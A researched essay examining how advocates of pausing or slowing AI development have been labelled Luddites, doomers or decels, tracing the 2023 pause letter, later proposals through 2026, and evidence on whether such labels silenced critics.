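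### The 2023 letter and the new labels

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were early signatories, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed.

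The letter said it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general", and asked laboratories to make existing systems more accurate and reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated this and added that products already on the market could stay there. It cited as precedents human cloning and the alteration of inherited human genes, both of which society had put on hold.

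The letter defined the scope of the pause more clearly than the condition for ending it. It called for a pause of six months, but also for rules ensuring that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knew how to show that for a large model. A reader could take the proposal for a short delay or for the start of an indefinite one. No leading laboratory paused, so nobody learned whether a pause would have ended after six months.

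Some of the sharpest critics of the AI moratorium letter wanted more regulation. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported their complaint that the signatories had missed the point. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper on language models was the letter's first citation, responded that companies deploying these systems were already causing harm, and that regulators should focus on transparency and exploited workers. On the other side, Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*, reported that more than 1,300 people signed a letter that July calling AI a "force for good, not a threat to humanity".

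The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm finances AI companies, replied to the warnings twice that year. In June he attacked "doomers" in a 7,000-word essay, according to Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which included a list of enemies. He described a "demoralization campaign" waged for six decades "against technology and against life", under names that included "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He also listed the precautionary principle, deceleration, central planning, monopolies and regulatory capture as enemies.

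Andreessen insisted that his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people. But he also diagnosed the people who held those ideas with *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, much as DuPont had diagnosed opponents of reactors. His list of enemies does not distinguish a company's fraud checks from a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed to the ongoing fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of what could happen when a company ignored risk management.

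Andreessen mentions Luddites once in the manifesto, alongside Communists, and describes both as howling continuously while markets and machines made everyone richer. On jobs, he cites David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which explains why even a country that is better at making everything gains from trade. He concludes that a properly free market guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology. He names Ricardo among his "patron saints", but Ricardo concluded in 1821 that workers could be right to fear machinery.

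New Savanna's *Effective accelerationism [e/acc]* (2023) quotes a *New York Times* report on effective accelerationism, a loose movement that formed on social media in 2022 and wanted AI to develop as fast as possible with no guardrails. Its members scorned "decels" and "doomers". Studio Dirt defined "decels" as "de-accelerationists" or "de-growthers", and also recorded "safetycels", for people who put safety first. The "-cel" ending was probably borrowed from "incel", an insulting word for a sexually frustrated man.

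"Luddite," "doomer" and "decel" accuse people of different things. Someone who calls a critic a Luddite usually means that the critic doesn't understand what machines will do for people, or prefers the past. A "doomer" supposedly overestimates machines, since fear of an AI takeover assumes that AI will be very capable. The word refers to a forecast rather than a policy, so a person can expect catastrophe and still think a pause is hopeless. "Decel" refers to a policy of slowing down, so it is often the most accurate of the three, but it can also cover a musician who wants AI companies to slow down until they pay for recordings and who may never have thought about extinction.

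An answer that rebuts one of these accusations may therefore fail to rebut another. Joy could point to his software to show he was no Luddite. Experience of building AI doesn't rebut "doomer", because that dispute is about what the systems will do next. Nor does it rebut "decel" if the builder does want to slow down. But the word "decel" doesn't indicate why someone wants to slow down or under what conditions. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) illustrates it with a sentence from the technology site TechCrunch, "The decels are still in favor of building new AI tech", which goes on to explain that they want to be more careful.

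"Decel" soon spread beyond AI, as "Luddite" had spread beyond machine breaking. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, applied it to Texas Republicans trying to protect fossil fuel plants from cheap solar power, and called the antinuclear movement of the 1970s perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the word to Donald Trump. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* suggests that accelerationism appealed to technologists who did not work on AI because they thought public worry about the whole industry had become entrenched.

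### Lost benefits, China and concentrated power

Andreessen's best argument is that people would die if AI were delayed. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and accidents of war, and that allowing those deaths by preventing the AI is "a form of murder". The word "murder" adds nothing to the argument, since murder requires an intention to kill. But the deaths would still happen, and supporters of a pause ought to take them into account.

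If AI would save a million lives a year, a made-up figure, then delaying it by six months would mean 500,000 deaths it could have prevented. If the pause also lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive, the two effects would balance at a reduction of one in 16,000. A supporter of the pause will think it easily achieves more than this. An opponent can reply that six months of discussion would not lower the chance at all, so the 500,000 people would die for no purpose. The dispute is therefore about what people would learn during the pause, and calling one side decels or the other murderers doesn't help to settle it.

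A second objection is that other countries would not stop. In his June essay, Andreessen (2023) treated Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk, and his manifesto warned that technologically weak democracies lose to "their autocratic rivals". This is a strong objection to an American pause. Stopping for six months would reduce a nine-month American lead to three months, but it would eliminate a four-month lead. The dangerous system may then be built anyway, under a government that Americans trust less.

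The objection is weaker against a pause that binds everyone, which the 2023 letter requested. But such a pause needs inspectors who can tell forbidden work from legitimate work that resembles it, a difficulty Joy had already recognized. Forbidden and permitted models are trained on the same kind of chips. In 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, so the warnings themselves might speed up the race.

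The third objection is that restraint gives a government, or the few companies it consults, a great deal of power over everyone else, because somebody has to decide which projects are too dangerous. Andreessen feared that regulation would protect a cartel of large companies. *Nature* worried that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. But developing the technology without restraint can concentrate power too. The 2023 letter objected to leaving decisions about the future of civilisation to "unelected tech leaders", and the Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy includes a future in which a tiny elite controls the machines. Anyone using this objection against a particular proposal has to show that its rules would concentrate power more than going ahead without them would.

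### When the builders ask for restraint

Critics have accused AI insiders as well as outsiders of ignorance, though that charge is hard to make against the head of an AI company. To some extent, his opponents have questioned his motives instead, but accusations of self-interest predate the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

Joy built technology himself, but one of his critics still called him ignorant. By 2016 ITIF was attributing warnings about AI to both ignorance and opportunism. In June 2023 Andreessen made the two charges against different groups, using an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling AI's Baptists "naive ideologues" and its bootleggers "cynical operators", who would end up with "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". Regulatory capture usually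 means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees, but in this dispute, as Fortune (2023) explained, it means that wealthy companies design rules only they could meet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently recommended licensing the most capable AI systems, while saying that he too opposed regulatory capture.

Vice President JD Vance made both complaints at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Arguing against heavy regulation, particularly in Europe, he made the accusation of timidity by saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also told the audience that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, they should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. A government could reasonably investigate that question for any given rule, but Vance presented it as a reason to suspect safety rules in general.

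The next large proposal came mostly from people with no company to protect. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

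It would be difficult to portray all the signatories of the superintelligence statement as ignorant of science or as hoping for a monopoly. The statement's weakness is that it names nobody to decide when scientists agree or when the public has consented, whereas California's moratorium on reactors named a commission to decide when the waste problem was solved. It also covers only superintelligence, so a company could sign it and continue nearly all its present work.

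That same month David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising President Trump on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic supported some state regulation of AI but had not asked for a halt. Sacks made the accusation before the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began calling for a slowdown.

The builders' requests became more direct in 2026. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Automated development here means AI systems doing more of the work of making better AI systems. The signatories wanted the means to slow down but had not necessarily decided to use them. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman,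 Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies that make the most capable models to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company that had made a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

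Some parts of the plan fit that description better than others. Assessments and outside tests would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's, so they could discourage new competitors. The waiting period would mostly restrain whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. A competitor with nothing new to hold back could use the two or three months to catch up. But if all the leading companies have to wait, each can slow down without fear of being overtaken by the others, which they may welcome. Sacks's charge would be stronger if he showed, for instance, that exempting small companies would keep the public just as safe.

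A proposal made for selfish reasons may still be a good one. As with the paper makers' objection to electronic drug labels, people with nothing to gain are also asking for restraint, and some want far more of it than Amodei does. Opponents of restraint can have financial interests too. Andreessen invests in companies that a slowdown would hurt, and Yampolskiy had warned in 2021 about sceptics with stock options. Rejecting arguments because of a financial interest would exclude most people in the industry from the debate about AI.

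A likely profit seems to attract accusations of self-interest more reliably than technical knowledge does. Critics called Joy ignorant although he built computers, perhaps because Sun stood to gain little from a halt to nanotechnology. They accuse Amodei of self-interest because his company sells the product that he wants the government to regulate. This pattern is narrower than a general shift from accusations of ignorance to accusations of self-interest, and it rests on a handful of prominent cases. A systematic count might show something different.

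In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason responded with *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

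The objection in that headline is useful because anyone can check it by comparing the listed traits with the systems people already use. If it is right, the sponsors can rewrite the definition. That month, Casar described a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. It is unclear whether the criticism influenced this. In early December, however, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again urged a pause and a ban.

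### Workers, artists and neighbours of data centres

Most people who object to AI in daily life are not asking for any of this. Artists and musicians complain that companies copy their work and their styles. Andreessen responded that AI could inspire new kinds of art, Fortune reported. That may be true, but it doesn't address an illustrator who wants to be asked for permission or paid. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. Britain's engineers wanted the same general kind of limit on use in 1956.

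NPR called "Luddite" a handy word for mocking anyone who questions the wonders of technology, citing David Friedberg's remark about jobs as an example. Worried about finding work, graduating students in 2026 booed speakers who praised AI. Some young people have accepted the name. Luddite clubs have spread on American campuses, mostly among students giving up smartphones out of concern for their mental health, and activists in New York organised a series of events without social media called "The Summer of Ludd".

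Opponents of data centres have other aims. A family worried about its electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds its own power station, or builds in another state. Neither would reassure someone who fears superintelligence, because the company could still train the same models. Amodei's waiting period would not lower electricity bills. A pause on new data centres, such as New York's, could serve both groups if it reduced the total computing power available for training, but a pause in one state may only move construction elsewhere.

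The two groups sometimes compete. *Nature* complained in 2023 that talk of future catastrophe helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them now. People who fear extinction can answer that settling every copyright claim would leave the larger danger in place. Calling both groups Luddites can make a reply to one seem to answer the other. If Friedberg is right that AI is not destroying jobs, that is good news for the graduates, but it does not show whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine.

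## How critics respond: disclaimers, milder proposals and silence

People who want AI slowed and expect to be called Luddites can respond in four ways. They can add a disclaimer that they are not against technology, ask for less than they want, ask for what they want under another name, or say nothing.

Critics can say they support a technology without changing what they ask for. A week after the date of the 2023 letter on pausing AI, APR (2023), a public radio broadcaster, carried an interview with Peter Stone, a computer scientist who sympathised with the letter. When the interviewer asked whether AI excited him, Stone called this "a fantastic time" to be in the field and said he would not favour stopping research. He still wanted people to slow down and think before racing to build the next bigger model.

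Critics who ask for less or say nothing change which proposals the public hears, but it is harder to trace these responses to the Luddite label. Critics who propose mild measures may not want stronger ones. Self-censorship means withholding a view because one expects social or professional harm from stating it. Showing that a critic did this requires evidence that they held the view at the time and kept quiet for that reason.

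### Russell and Tegmark in 2015 and 2023

When ITIF nominated AI "alarmists" for its Luddite award in December 2015, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark answered that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it continued, by keeping AI beneficial. Russell, at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Tegmark, at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute. Both signed the pause letter just over seven years after their response.

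Much of their 2015 reply is a disclaimer. They noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computing and control theory, had also warned about superhuman machines, and wrote that if such people, along with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They also argued that safety research could protect AI from a slowdown, because an accident like the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market plunge, might damage public confidence in AI and hold back research.

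Yet in the same reply, Russell and Tegmark openly defended a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. ITIF had also attacked the campaign for this ban, and the two compared the campaign's supporters to the biologists and chemists who had backed the bans on biological and chemical weapons. If they had been hiding a wish for restraint because they feared the Luddite label, they would have had good reason to drop this demand too, since it had helped earn them the label.

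The label does not seem to have frightened the people around them much either. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* lists as a misconception the idea that only "luddites who don't know much about AI" worry about it. The audience laughed loudly when Russell mentioned this idea in a talk in Puerto Rico, though the institute still thought it common enough to need correcting.

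Other evidence suggests that in 2015 they meant what they wrote. A Future of Life Institute position statement reprinted by Pressenza describes a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. For AI, according to the statement, the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter" by supporting safety research. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Tegmark's hope that AI would help civilisation flourish "like never before", provided people kept it beneficial.

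Many people who worried about AI thought they had time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that its author and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted more research because the problem was hard, not because they thought it would probably arrive within two decades. Someone with that forecast would have had little reason to want a pause in 2015.

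Russell gave his own reasons against banning AI research in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. In passages quoted by The Next Web, he wrote that ending the research would mean giving up "a golden opportunity to improve the human condition". He added that nobody knew in advance which ideas and equations to ban, or could expect to enforce the ban. According to *Russell’s Human Compatible*, a review of the book, he wanted safety work to begin at once even if the danger was eighty years away, though he acknowledged that it might be much closer.

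Russell was open about his alarm, and contradicted his colleagues in the headline of an article adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. His published objections to a ban are specific, and nothing about them suggests an excuse, though he may have felt less free to ask for a halt, which would have invited more ridicule.

Time's *Stuart Russell* reports that by 2023 rapid advances had made him more pessimistic about whether researchers would learn to make general-purpose AI safe before somebody built it. He told a World Economic Forum podcast that he had signed the letter because the technology was moving faster than governments, and regulation needed time to catch up. He also complained that people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. On his reading, supporting the letter was consistent with what he had written in 2019, because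 pausing the largest models does not require anyone to decide which equations to forbid.

The growth of AI models had also weakened his objection about enforcement. In the interview *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark pointed out that training the largest models took huge collections of specialised chips, which few companies made, in buildings that used megawatts of power and were visible from space. An inspector could look for those, whereas nobody could have inspected the thoughts of AI researchers in 2015. Tegmark admitted that smaller, more efficient models would make the danger harder to contain.

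In the same interview, Tegmark gave the best testimony that the label mattered. He said that before the letter, people had a great deal of pent-up anxiety but had not voiced it "out of fear of being branded Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he had never expected an immediate pause.

Tegmark was describing other people's fear, and he did not say that he had hidden a wish of his own. He was speaking six months after the letter and explaining why it was a success even though it had not produced a pause. He began the same answer with a different explanation, that AI had progressed much faster than many people expected. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought machines with GPT-4's command of language were decades away.

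Russell and Tegmark probably changed their minds. In 2023, Tegmark called for safety standards that would "slow down the riskiest developments." This conflicts with the goal stated in 2015, but by 2023 he expected the danger much sooner. The Luddite label clearly shaped how they presented their case in 2015, since they were answering people who had just used it, but little evidence suggests that it kept them from asking for a pause.

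### Grace's essay on slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, three months before the letter, Katja Grace argued that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down without much thought (Grace, 2022). Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In her parody of the conversation, some people propose to build a perfectly good, godlike AI to save the world, then give up after fifteen years of work. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they are not delusional.

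For Grace, slowing AI down could mean less funding for the whole field, researchers moving from riskier projects to safer ones, or a halt to some kinds of work until researchers were confident it was safe. She tentatively thought this was a good idea, but mainly wanted people to consider it. She also warned that she saw a large community through "a one-person window".

Her essay lists many reasons people gave her for rejecting a slowdown, followed by motives she thought less respectable. One such motive is that people who are deeply grateful for what technology has done "can find it painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". Unlike the fear Tegmark described, this discomfort doesn't require anyone to call them Luddites, because it comes from their own picture of themselves as friends of progress. It would also be very hard for others to notice, since someone who drops a thought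 because it is unpleasant never forms a proposal they could later admit to hiding.

In a section headed "Technological choice is not luddism", Grace answered that some technologies are better than others, and that a person who loves technology should want the good ones. If AI is very likely to destroy the world, she wrote, leaving it out of a technological utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. This is a good reply to the claim that anyone who opposes one technology must oppose them all. It does not show that AI is that dangerous, which Grace stated as a condition.

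She also argued that restraint is ordinary. Her examples of valuable technologies slowed for safety or ethical reasons include human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium linked to 500,000 deaths a year. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban shows that governments do restrain technologies with large benefits, but it also supports opponents of restraint, since the delay may have led to many deaths.

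The most direct statement about the label in Grace's essay is a quotation from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He expected any attempt to slow AI through regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to backfire by making AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

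Byrnes therefore treated name-calling as a practical problem. If AI researchers despised the people who worked on safety, he reasoned, they would stop listening to them, and the technical work would suffer. The label gave him a reason not to ask for a slowdown, but it was one of four insults, and he already thought the request would fail. He also stated his reasoning openly, so this was not self-censorship in the usual sense.

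Grace replied that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that many already took the risk seriously. Some people had called it "defecting" to push for slower progress against the wishes of friends who built AI. Grace thought it was more honest to say that the safety community might be punished for doing so. She added that the "defecting" argument applied only to that community, so people outside it could ask for slower progress without betraying anyone.

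### A disputed taboo

A writer using the pseudonym "lc" had complained before Grace did. In April 2022 lc asked, on a forum popular with people who worry about AI, why so few of them were trying to persuade researchers at the leading laboratories to stop. Comparing AI to Iran's nuclear programme, lc argued that Israel's military planners value every year of delay, even though Iran might get the bomb eventually, and that people who expected AI to kill everyone ought to value delay at least as much. But lc had found that thinking this way was "quasi-taboo".

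One reader, who had discussed the idea with various people for five years, objected that it was not taboo and that failing to win agreement was not the same as meeting a taboo. Another did feel an inhibition that was hard to put into words, a little like being about to ask a stranger a silly question. A third felt no such inhibition. The original writer then conceded that "taboo" was the wrong word for what had just seemed to be "a lot of weird resistance". But later that year Grace agreed with lc that a quasi-taboo seemed to exist, and added that it needed its own explanation.

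The reader who had discussed the idea for five years had argued against it for much of that time, on strategic grounds. The reader reasoned that governments had struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists were nearly unanimous, and that the only acknowledged experts on AI were the people building it, as if petroleum engineers were the only authorities on the climate. The safety community therefore had to win those experts over and should not antagonise them by calling for bans yet. The reader changed position partly because the forecast date for human-level AI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030, which left less time for persuasion.

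Another commenter remarked that the forum's position now seemed to be that of "AI Luddites". The post still received a very high score from readers' votes. One reader wondered whether the apparent consensus against slowing AI had ever been real, or whether people had opposed the idea because they thought everyone else did. Votes are anonymous and easy to cast, which makes them better evidence of private opinion than signed comments, though a reader may also vote for a post because it raises a good question.

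The two people who tried the conversation reported better results than Byrnes had predicted. lc argued politely for an hour with members of EleutherAI, a group that released large language models, and thought some of them made sincere admissions. Grace found that people moved towards her view as she argued with them. But neither audience was hostile, since many of the EleutherAI members already shared lc's worries and Grace was mostly talking to people near her own community.

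Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, later made a harsher accusation against influential people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much work on AI safety. She said they were terrified of being seen as "Luddites" for opposing a dangerous technology. Her other explanations were that some of them worked for Anthropic and some thought of themselves as a technocratic elite. She also said that they had refused her grants because protests were not to their taste.

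The person Elmore was arguing with thought she was describing a minority, and cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who preferred to save political effort for a later pause, when AI would be more dangerous and a binding agreement among the great powers might be possible. Elmore answered that a campaign has to start asking long before it needs the result. She knew these people well, so her testimony deserves some weight. But she quoted nobody who admitted to fearing the word "Luddite", and any of her other explanations would account for the same reluctance. If she was refused grants for organising protests, that would be a real cost of asking for restraint, though a funder might also refuse because it thought protests did not work.

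### Renaming the request and asking for less

Grace suspected that her colleagues were "wincing" at the words "slow down AI" and considering the idea only under another name, such as "differential progress" (advancing safer kinds of research ahead of more dangerous ones). She admitted that this suspicion might be unfair. Differential progress is also a somewhat different proposal, because it can leave the total amount of AI research unchanged.

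A clearer case arose in a debate among people who favoured restraint. One of them advised campaigners to ask for regulation instead of a pause, with a rule forbidding companies to release a very large model unless they could prove it safe. A reader pointed out that nobody knew how to prove this, so the rule would amount to a pause. Public opinion was a reason to call it regulation anyway. A survey quoted in the debate estimated that 51 percent of the public supported a pause on AI research, and that 70 percent wanted AI regulated roughly as medicines are.

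The employees and executives who called for restraint in 2026 spoke of "pacing" AI. They may have chosen the word because it sounds gentler than "slowing" or "pausing", though it also fits because they asked for less than a general halt.

Milder proposals caused more bitterness. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe published an attack on Leahy's colleagues. They wrote that many people had told them privately that it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped. But these people thought a halt was infeasible, and feared that asking for one would make others dismiss their smaller requests. So in public they supported "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to meet certain safety conditions before it builds or releases more capable models. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain, and complained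 that it made an honest demand for a halt look like the opinion of a few extremists.

This is the strongest evidence that people publicly asked for less than they privately wanted, but it comes from those people's opponents, who mostly don't name them. Leahy and Gabe's readers raised two good objections. First, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, so long as they don't deny wanting $20. Second, many of the silent colleagues may not have believed that progress should stop, in which case Leahy and Gabe were treating disagreement as dishonesty.

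At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. He said the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, remarked that Altman had not stated his worst fear. That answer was milder than his earlier statement, but as the head of an AI company he has little reason to fear being called a Luddite, and he has customers, investors and regulators to think about.

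### Other reasons for not asking

Several explanations besides the label could produce the same silence. Grace listed many of them, taking some from the blogger Scott Alexander.

The first is arms-race reasoning, the belief that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will get there first. Grace tested it with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses one unit, but a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten units. Building is always the better choice in this game. If the rival builds, a player loses ten units by holding back and only one by building too.

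Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* that everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. A player who builds alone can expect −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. This beats the zero each player gets if both hold back only when *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, joining in yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 percent.

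| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

The payoffs are invented, and Grace noted that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction costs each player 1,000 units instead of ten, the 45 percent threshold falls to just under 1 percent. The 90 percent threshold stays the same, because a player who holds back faces the same danger from the rival. Grace reported that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent. At that level, players facing that loss should hold back together but not alone. So a person can sincerely want a joint pause and oppose a one-sided one without fearing being called a Luddite.

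Others thought a slowdown was futile. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 letter, and later said that a pause would need the whole world, including China, and somebody to monitor it. He also thought a long moratorium might do harm, because chips would keep improving and, when it ended, a lone programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has now.

Friendship was another reason, since many people who worried about AI had friends at the companies building it and thought those friendships helped keep safety on the companies' agenda. Some also hoped for so much from AI that waiting seemed a terrible loss. Grace observed that a short delay would hardly matter to later generations, but people alive now might die just before AI could have given them very long lives.

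These explanations lead to different predictions about who would ask for restraint first, when others would join them, and whether private views would differ from public ones. The explanations should include the expectation that AI was far off, which seems to explain much of what Russell and Tegmark did.

| Explanation | Who asks first | When others join | Private and public views |
|---|---|---|---|
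| Fear of the label | People whom ridicule cannot hurt much | After someone respected has asked | Differ |
| AI seemed far off | People who expect it soonest | After surprising advances | Match |
| Arms-race reasoning | People who think rivals would stop too | When a joint pause looks enforceable | Match |
| Belief that a slowdown is futile | People hopeful about politics | When the public or governments take an interest | Differ, since people may want a pause but not recommend it |
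| Friendship with AI companies | People without such friends | When the friendships weaken or the companies ask too | May differ |
| Hope for AI's benefits | People who expect the least from AI | When the danger seems to outweigh the benefits | Match |

### Checking the predictions against the dates

Several explanations fit the people who spoke first. lc used a pseudonym, which gives some protection against ridicule, but pseudonyms were common on that forum. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who had spent several years reading about AI safety, founded PauseAI in 2023. He had less to lose than an AI researcher if people in the field considered him a Luddite, but he also had fewer friends there to offend.

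Fear of being called Luddites does not easily explain why Russell and Tegmark waited until 2023 to ask for a pause. Russell co-wrote the main AI textbook, so he could survive being called ignorant of the field, and ITIF had already called both men's cause Luddite in 2015. If that fear held people back, these two should have been among the first to ask. Bill Joy, whose reputation was just as secure, had called for relinquishment in 2000.

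The timing also suggests that the advance of AI prompted at least the first people to speak out. lc and Grace both wrote before the letter, when nobody as prominent as its signatories had made the subject respectable. Grace's essay appeared three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but she had already been discussing the idea for many months. The letter is dated eight days after the release of GPT-4. The reader who had opposed a halt for years gave two reasons for changing sides, one of which was that they now expected advanced AI sooner.

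Events after the letter fit Tegmark's account better. Over the next six months no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4, but the Senate held hearings and politicians began to ask openly about the danger. Tegmark credited the letter. It may deserve some credit, but hundreds of millions of people had also been trying ChatGPT, which Russell thought had given them a taste of what real AI would be like. Public interest would probably have grown without the letter.

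Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, the heads of the leading companies, all declined to sign in 2023 but supported a slowdown in September 2026. By then people had been discussing the idea in public for more than three years, so fear of the label can hardly explain the wait. The wait could instead reflect Hassabis's stated worry about China and monitoring, the commercial cost of stopping, or a belief that the danger had grown.

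Private views are the hardest to check. Leahy and Gabe describe a gap between what people said in private and in public, but belief in futility would produce the same gap, and it was the first reason their unnamed colleagues gave. When someone on the forum asked why more people did not support PauseAI, most who answered said that a pause was unrealistic, that it would use up political influence, or that they disagreed with the organisation's particular demands. One person supported PauseAI publicly but admitted to feeling silly about it, because protests seemed low in status and research seemed high.

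The testimony of Byrnes, Grace and Tegmark shows that the label was one reason some people were reluctant to call for slower AI, but not how many people it silenced or whether any prominent critic asked for less because of it. The evidence suggests that Russell and Tegmark did not, though a private message from 2015 in which either of them wished for a pause would change that.

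## What experiments and surveys show about stigmatising labels

Tegmark and Byrnes both expected the Luddite label to do harm, but they may have misjudged how much. Experiments can test two parts of their worry: whether a dismissive label turns an audience against a proposal, and whether people who expect disapproval keep quiet. No published experiment appears to have tested how audiences respond to the words "Luddite", "doomer", "decel" or "anti-technology", so the closest evidence comes from studies of other labels and causes.

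### Names for claims and names for people

Speakers can use "conspiracy theory", like "Luddite", to dismiss a suspicion without answering it. Many scholars had assumed that calling a claim a conspiracy theory makes it less believable, but nobody had tested this until Wood ran two experiments on paid online survey takers in the United States, reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*.

In the first experiment, 150 people rated how likely they found 15 general suspicions, such as a government staging terrorist attacks on its own soil, and five real episodes from American history, such as secret mind-control experiments. Some participants saw all the items called "ideas", while the rest saw them called "conspiracy theories". On average, participants rated the suspicions 2.46 out of 5 under either name. They rated the real episodes 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference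 that chance could easily explain.

Those participants may already have made up their minds, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. 802 people read a mock news story in which Canada's governing party denied spending public money on its re-election campaign. The headline used either the words "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". Readers rated the accusations 4.81 out of 7 under the first headline and 4.89 under the second, a gap of 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small.

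This result counts against the idea that a dismissive name discredits whatever it is applied to, but it may not hold for "Luddite". Wood suggests that films have given conspiracies glamour, which may cancel out some of the scorn. People may also think badly of conspiracy theorists without thinking badly of their theories, and "Luddite" is a name for a person. Finally, the participants answered anonymously, and they might have been quicker to reject a claim with an embarrassing name if colleagues had been watching.

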